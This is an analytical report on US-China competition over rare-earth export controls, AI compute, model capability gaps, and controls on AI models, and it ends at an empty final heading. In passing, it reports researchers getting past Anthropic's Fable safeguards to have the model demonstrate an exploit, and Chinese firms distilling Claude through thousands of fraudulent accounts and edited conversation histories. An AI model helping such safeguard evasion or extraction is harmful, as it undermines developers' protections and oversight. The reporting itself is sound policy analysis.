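After Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium), and magnets containing them, to any country. Exports fell sharply in April and May while companies waited for licences. Ford stopped making its Explorer SUV in Chicago because it ran out of magnets, according to HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale* (2026), a Romanian summary of BBC reporting. Other carmakers in Europe and the United States also cut production.

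MOFCOM then approved more licences, and exports recovered over the following months. By December 2025 it had begun giving selected exporters general licences, so they didn't have to apply for each shipment. But buyers outside China kept paying more. The IEA (2026) found that European prices for gallium, dysprosium and terbium were around five times as high as Chinese prices, and germanium almost three times as high. Johnston's average price for dysprosium oxide, which excludes shipping, fell from $257 to $239 a kilogram in 2025. The permits had caused the shortage, since China had enough metal.

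Shortages of rare earths do much more damage than high prices, because a manufacturer cannot ship a car that is missing a part such as the steering motor. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add about 0.1% to the cost of the car, which a manufacturer can easily pay.

### How the October 2025 rules copied American ones

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced much broader controls. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, along with equipment and technology for processing rare earths. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make and sell outside China. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this as a first for the Chinese export control system.

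China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, targets and parts if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a Japanese company selling a $1,000 motor to a German customer would have to apply to the ministry if the motor's magnets contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Each seller would also have to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content, so that the obligation followed the material down the supply chain.

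MOFCOM would refuse nearly all export applications for military users. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines and materials used to produce them, and on items for research on AI with potential military uses. A source familiar with ASML said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*.

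Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies three American models for the rules. One is the foreign direct product rule that BIS used against Huawei. MOFCOM likewise claimed control over some foreign products because their makers had used Chinese technology for refining or magnet-making. The 0.1% test resembles the American "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts, though the American threshold is usually 25%. MOFCOM also extended its restrictions to subsidiaries in which a restricted company owns at least half the shares, ten days after BIS adopted a similar 50% rule.

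The American chip rule applies to particular destinations and buyers, while the Chinese one covered trade between any two places outside mainland China. That breadth would have made the Chinese rule much harder to enforce. BIS can concentrate on a few advanced chip factories, but thousands of companies put magnets into motors, sensors and machines. MOFCOM would have depended on their declarations and on the threat of cutting off violators. It would also have learned a great deal about who buys what from whom. Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because MOFCOM suspended the parts about foreign-made goods in November 2025, before they were due to take effect on 1 December.

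The IEA estimates that fully implementing the controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about half of it in the car industry. This figure is the value of the goods that depend on these materials, so it is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. MOFCOM would have granted some licences, and companies would have drawn on stocks or redesigned some products.

### How far minerals changed American policy

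Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. After he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the two governments agreed to a truce. MOFCOM suspended the October rules for a year. In a separate notice, it also suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Trump cut one of his tariffs on China, and BIS suspended its 50% rule for a year.

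The 50% rule is the clearest evidence that minerals changed American technology policy, because American officials had usually presented export controls as a security matter outside trade talks. An earlier sign came in July 2025, when Washington lifted its May restriction on sales of chip-design software to China after Beijing agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Lutnick also said that month that the return of Nvidia's H20 to the Chinese market was part of the deal on magnets. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) concludes that the Chinese controls "helped pressure Washington to back down." Nvidia's lobbying and the cost of the tariffs to American consumers probably also mattered.

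China won much less relief from the older and more important controls. BIS kept its limits on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, and Trump refused to allow B30A sales. In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. So far, China's mineral controls have worked better against new American restrictions than against established ones.

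Beijing did not respond by restricting mineral exports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) that reimposing rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and that Xi would do better to work through Trump and the friendlier members of his administration. The threat of controls can still deter Washington, but China would lose its tariff relief if it carried the threat out.

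### What is on hold, and until when

*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments formalised a short extension of the truce on 9 November 2026. MOFCOM separately extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban on 24 November, and that pause ends on a different date from the one on rare earth curbs.

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
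|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter graphite checks | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
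| Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore leaves most of the licensing system in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States without dismantling its export control regime (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). A day after the gallium extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and MOFCOM said it reserved the right to respond.

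In January 2026 China also tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan. From 29 December it will require licences to export some legged robots, robot joints and related software, including robots that can move at 20 kilometres an hour or more. MOFCOM cites military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) interprets the robot controls as a possible sign that Beijing will use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains the way it has used minerals.

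### The American and allied reply

Chinese producers can undercut new refineries, which makes private investors reluctant to fund them. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant country cost between 20% and over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. Molycorp, which once owned the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices collapsed.

In July 2025 the Defense Department tried to protect the mine's present owner, MP Materials, from the same fate. It agreed to take a stake of about 15% and guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium oxide for ten years. The government pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. At the 2025 average price of $69 given by the USGS, it would pay $41 a kilogram. The guarantee costs the government more when Chinese prices are low, which is also when an unsupported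 refinery would close. The department also lent the company $150 million to separate heavy rare earths.

Washington has spent much less on gallium. The Energy Department offered up to $6 million for research, and the Defense Department gave $29.9 million to a company that plans to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste in Louisiana.

In early 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a stockpile of rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. A stockpile can only supply factories temporarily while they look for another supplier. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of at-risk imports of magnet rare earths, from oxides to finished magnets, for about $200 million.

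American allies have more of the ore and some of the refineries. On 20 October 2025, the United States and Australia agreed to provide at least $1 billion for projects in each country within six months, and Japan signed a similar framework with Washington a week later. A US government lender approved $465 million for a Brazilian mine rich in dysprosium and terbium, and an Australian company announced a plant in Malaysia to separate heavy rare earths. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but they have paid out much less.

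### How long replacement would take

The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest about $60 billion over a decade to meet their own demand for magnet rare earths. That is modest compared with what technology companies spend on data centres, but plants also need trained workers and specialised machines. For one process that improves magnets, only one company outside China supplies the equipment, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. The October 2025 controls on processing equipment would make this problem worse.

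Even with planned expansions, the mines and plants already operating outside China would meet only about half of non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of demand for refined ones, and less than a fifth of demand for magnets. New projects would narrow these gaps, but companies have announced far more mines than magnet factories. Chinese gallium should be quicker to replace because the amounts are tiny and several other countries have produced it before, but producers there would need a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

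### Whether the leverage weakens with use

China's share of rare-earth refining is already falling, as it should be if Fishman is right that every use of a chokepoint encourages others to build around it. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) records a drop from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, thanks to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. It projects a share of 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. But a supplier with 70% of the market can still do a lot of damage, especially if it makes an even larger share of the magnets.

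In gallium, by contrast, China still had 99% of the market in 2025, after two years of controls, and its output had grown. For the other minerals the IEA tracks, the average share of the leading refining country rose from 70% to 72% between 2023 and 2025.

China also restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan. The Japanese government worked with manufacturers to reduce their use of rare earths, and Japan's demand is now 30% lower than it was then. Most other countries went back to buying cheap Chinese magnets once the shortage had passed, and China's share of magnet production kept growing. To depend less on China, buyers have to keep paying for alternatives after a crisis ends, but each company saves money by leaving that to others.

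The truce gives them the same temptation. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share on record, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), a German investors' report. American defence contractors have the least choice, because China already refuses to supply them and, from 1 January 2027, American rules will also forbid them to buy magnets made in China or from Chinese materials. They need far fewer magnets than carmakers do and can pass the extra cost on to the government, so they will probably be able to do without Chinese supplies years before the car industry can.

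## How far apart the two countries are

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China and spends far more on adding to it, while China generates about twice as much electricity. Yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, which is less than one would expect from the difference in compute.

### Compute, money and electricity

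No government publishes a count of its country's AI chips, so every national total is an estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 the five biggest American owners had the equivalent of around 14 million H100 chips. They imply about 2 million for all of China, if smuggled chips made up a third of its compute. On these estimates, the five companies had about seven times as much compute as China, though the true ratio could be quite different.

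China's total is growing fast. The Institute for Progress expected it to reach 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100 equivalents that same year, and most of those will go to American companies if past shares hold.

The gap in spending is at least as wide. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. This comparison leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and the Chinese state, which has a new $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics among its main targets. It also includes some American spending on things other than AI. Adjusting for these would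 probably not close the ninefold difference.

Money may now be less of a problem than chips for some Chinese start-ups. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.

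Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it does little for frontier AI while chips are scarce. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. By a rough calculation, AI needs only a small share of the total. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 4.6 million of them would draw about 6.4 gigawatts. China's power stations produce well over 1,000 gigawatts on average. Huawei's systems use more power for the same work, but even three times that draw would be under 2% of China's supply.

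### How far behind the best Chinese models are

To express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, evaluators combine scores from many tests into one measure of capability. They then find the first American model that did as well as a given Chinese model and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This is the best measure of a general lag because it covers many skills and compares each country's best models over several years.

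CAISI uses a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of the task − capability of the model))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated its capability at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI estimates both models' capability and tasks' difficulty from the test results, and every 400 points of capability multiply a model's odds of success by ten. On a task whose difficulty equals V4 Pro's capability, V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success and GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also finds that the best American models generally lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months, close to Epoch AI's average.

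DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, a smaller gap than CAISI found, because the two used different tests. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, where both scored above 95%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test is better evidence, because developers can tune a model for public tests, and the answers to those tests can end up in its training data. CAISI may have a stake in the outcome, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

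Figures that express the gap as a percentage have the same problem. When leading models all approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if one of them is much better at harder work. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October.

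Several newer measurements give shorter lags than seven or eight months. Clark (2026, *Import AI 465*) quotes a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study that compared the cyber skills of two Chinese models with those of earlier closed models. Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
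| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, many skills | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, many skills | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, all fields tested | July 2026 | About 6 months |
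| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, cyber skills | July 2026 | About 4 months |

The four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, which is not the same as the gap between countries, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American companies publish some open ones. AISI's result covers one field, though it probably reflects real progress there, since the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's two reports each cover a single Chinese model.

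A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because the frontier moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. Epoch AI measures the frontier's average pace at 14 points a year, so that seven-point difference would take six months to close at that pace.

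Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, gave the best support so far for the view that China has caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July K3 beat the newest models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 ranked third in the world on a widely used index in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by September.

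K3 was also much weaker in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 was close to the frontier in some kinds of work for a few weeks, but it did not erase China's general lag. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

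### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Suppose a model's capability depended only on its training compute, and that the compute behind leading models grew fivefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need t years to reach the leader's present level:

5^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

By the same formula, a sevenfold shortage would mean a lag of more than 14 months, twice what Epoch AI measured. A shortage of only about 2.6 times would produce a seven-month lag. National totals are an imperfect guide, because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one training run while American companies spread theirs across many models and users. But the estimated gap in training compute between individual models is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released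 in November 2025. Its more speculative figure for GPT-5 is 16 times as high, so something besides training compute must be shortening the lag.

Better algorithms are a large part of the answer. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts," a model divided into parts, only a few of which process each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so it does less than a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model that size. DeepSeek also changed its models' attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, so that it skips most of the comparisons in a long text. Other developers store parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones, although very low precision can make a model worse.

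Followers also save compute by avoiding the leader's mistakes. An American company may run many failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a Chinese company that reads about the method can skip most of them. American companies benefit too, because Chinese developers publish detailed reports on their methods, which American companies can apply with more chips.

Chinese companies also have more chips than the export rules were meant to allow, through renting and smuggling. Some companies have trained their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and credits Chinese researchers with real innovations. Both views can be right, because distillation mostly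 helps with the later stages of training and a developer still needs a strong model to start from.

### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scored almost 14 points lower on the index. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million in chip time. That figure left out research, failed experiments and the price of the chips, though many people took it for the whole cost of matching OpenAI.

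R1 proved that a Chinese company could train a very good model on restricted hardware, but not that Chinese companies had a lasting advantage in efficiency. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that matched R1's score with only about 20% more training compute.

DeepSeek's progress after R1 is better evidence of the limits of its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, barely more than R1. Over those ten months DeepSeek gained about five points on the index, while the frontier was rising at 14 points a year. CAISI placed V4 Pro, released in April 2026, eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek may have been saving its chips for V4 during 2025, and other Chinese companies kept closer to the frontier. Still, the record suggests that clever engineering gave DeepSeek one large gain but could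 not fully replace growth in compute afterwards.

V4 Pro remained cheap to use, though only modestly cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

### Whether the controls widened the gap

Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first broad chip controls, so it does not measure the lag without them. The lag has not grown steadily since then. Opponents of the controls can cite this as evidence of failure, but a steady lag would also be expected if the controls held China back while better algorithms and rented chips helped it advance.

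There are good reasons to think that the controls did hold China back. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years. At that rate, the gap between the best chip and one that meets a fixed limit grows more than fourfold in three years. The lack of compute also makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit. Qian writes that their researchers have less freedom to try new ideas because of the shortage, and that their pay is roughly an eighth of what American companies offer.

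The developers' own plans also support this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that chips available in China could not make up for the loss of overseas compute. As a result, Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and released GLM-5.4 instead in late November. GLM-5.4 is built on a model a quarter of that size, but Zhipu claimed that a new design let it perform like a much larger one.

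It is much harder to say how many months the controls added. By the formula above, they would explain the whole seven-month lag only if Chinese developers would have had about 2.6 times as much compute without them. Starting from 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, the developers would have needed another 3.2 million. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $96 billion, nearly twice Alibaba's three-year budget. Several large companies could have raised that sum together, but only with difficulty, so a shortage of capital probably explains some of the lag.

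A firmer estimate would require knowing what would have happened without controls. The most important unknown is how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, and how many their government would have let them buy, since Beijing's own import limits caused part of the shortage in 2026. It is also unclear whether Chinese researchers would have worked as hard on efficiency if they had plenty of chips, and how far Huawei would have progressed without captive customers. American companies might have spent less if they had felt less pressure to stay ahead of China, or more if China had seemed closer to catching up.

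On balance, the controls have probably lengthened China's lag by a few months, and they have widened the gap in compute by much more. Chan similarly told Feng that the gap between models would widen for now, and that the real benchmark would be Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

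### Training a model and serving it to users

Tests of models measure how good one copy is, not how many copies a country can run. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so a model has used as much compute on answers as on training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the earlier example of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion tokens. A hundred million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would use that many in a month.

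A country with a seventh of the compute can put enough chips into one training run to stay within several months of the frontier, but it cannot serve as many users or run as many AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more tokens than a chat does. If the economic and military value of AI comes mainly from using it at scale, the sevenfold gap in compute is a better guide to the two countries' positions than the seven-month lag. Efficient models reduce the disadvantage, and open-weight releases let foreign users run Chinese models on their own chips. But Chinese developers earn much less from models they give away, so they have less money to develop new ones.

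Training is also becoming more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model writes many answers to the same problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so this stage needs chips that generate text quickly. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, accounted for about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026, while the initial training on large amounts of text would fall from 67% to 7%. Chinese companies that are short of fast memory therefore face the same bottleneck in improving a model as in serving it, and they can't use the chips they assign to customers for the next release.

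## Controls on the AI models themselves

The United States has also tried to control AI models, which are much harder to restrict than chips because a trained model is only a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That fits on one drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 20 minutes. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice that someone has taken it.

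A company can keep a model's parameters, or weights, secret on its own servers, but it still has to let customers use the model. It usually does this through an API (application programming interface), which carries a customer's prompt to the model and returns the answer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights then stay in the United States and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. Customers can also use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights altogether if it publishes them, as many Chinese companies do.

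### The Diffusion Rule's licence for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to put model weights under export control. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would reach that threshold. Few models of the time came close. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released that August, is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

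According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export such weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad on advanced American chips. A Malaysian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips might therefore have needed American permission to send the weights to China.

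The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have freed some American models from control. Exempting these closed models made sense because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download something as good. But the exemption for open models let a developer avoid the licence requirement by releasing its model to everyone, including China. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well the weight controls would have worked.

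### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

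Formally, the letter imposed a licence requirement on a single company, as BIS had done to Nvidia over the H20. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk for China and Russia. The letter, however, applied to people from every foreign country.

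The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, shutting Fable off did not keep any capability from China in this case. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the underlying model could do much more than the report showed. The best closed models have a real lead in hacking. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in about 20.

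On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, computing power for testing, and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

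### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department treated the use of a model through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that cloud services fall outside its rules, and three of its opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, applied this to the remote use of software.

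Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's reading stretches the rules considerably, because a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with much labor, work back from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

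The order did cut off access, because Anthropic runs the servers that answer its customers and could switch the models off within hours. Anthropic could not shut out Chinese intelligence officers while still serving ordinary users, because an officer can use a false name and a server in another country. The letter of 26 June dealt with this by naming who could use Mythos, which is much easier to enforce but excludes nearly all customers.

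Allies had also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the episode with Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so many will probably turn to open-weight models as a safeguard, and the strongest of those are often Chinese.

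### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher." A developer with full access to the teacher can use the probability it gives to every possible next token. The student then learns by reducing this quantity, summed over all possible tokens:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability of the token × logarithm of the student's probability of it)

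The loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities match. If the teacher gives "snow" a 60% chance and "rain" 30%, the student learns that both words are plausible and that "snow" is more likely. An API customer usually sees only the word the teacher produced, so the formula assigns that word a probability of 1 and the others 0. The student therefore learns less from each token. The teacher's reasoning steps partly make up for this because they show how it reached an answer.

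AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which American companies' terms of service forbid. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

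Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, data about the requests, and information from other companies. It published totals and examples but not its logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

If 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token training run. But later stages of training need far less data. When DeepSeek published R1, it reported using about 800,000 examples to turn much smaller models into good reasoners. By that standard, MiniMax could have gained a great deal from the exchanges attributed to it, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would probably have improved only particular skills.

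DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model might contain text written by those models. This explanation is plausible because such text was common online by then, but it is very hard for outsiders to disprove.

Anthropic reported further large-scale distillation attempts in October 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company stopped users from editing conversation history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and isolated its models from one another more strictly. Such measures make distillation slower and more expensive but are unlikely to end it. A distiller can spread its requests over thousands of accounts that look like those of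 ordinary customers, and stricter limits also inconvenience real customers.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Open release helps a Chinese company win foreign users who would not send their data to a server in China, because they can run the model themselves. The company also gets free development work from outside developers. Jin and colleagues compared official models with versions adapted by other developers and found that the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one family in 2024, and Moonshot and Zhipu moved from a mixed approach to a more open one.

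The Chinese government supports open-source development partly as protection against foreign pressure, since companies don't have to worry about losing access to a model they have already downloaded. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in 2026.

Jin and colleagues tested whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers further in this direction. They counted "forks," the copies developers make of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub so that they can change it. Their counts covered the five weeks before and after four events: the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they classed as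 Chinese (about one extra fork of each project every seven weeks), and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

The paper's method of assigning forks to countries is a serious weakness. It counted every fork made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a popular new model would lead to more forks regardless of US policy.

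The study also finds that after October 2022 the number of papers on saving compute by Chinese researchers rose relative to the number by Americans. It compares numbers of papers rather than shares, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could explain part of the rise. The results fit the idea that controls encouraged openness, but they are weak evidence that controls caused it. Chinese policy favoured open source before the first broad chip controls, and companies had good commercial reasons to follow it.

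### Proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States

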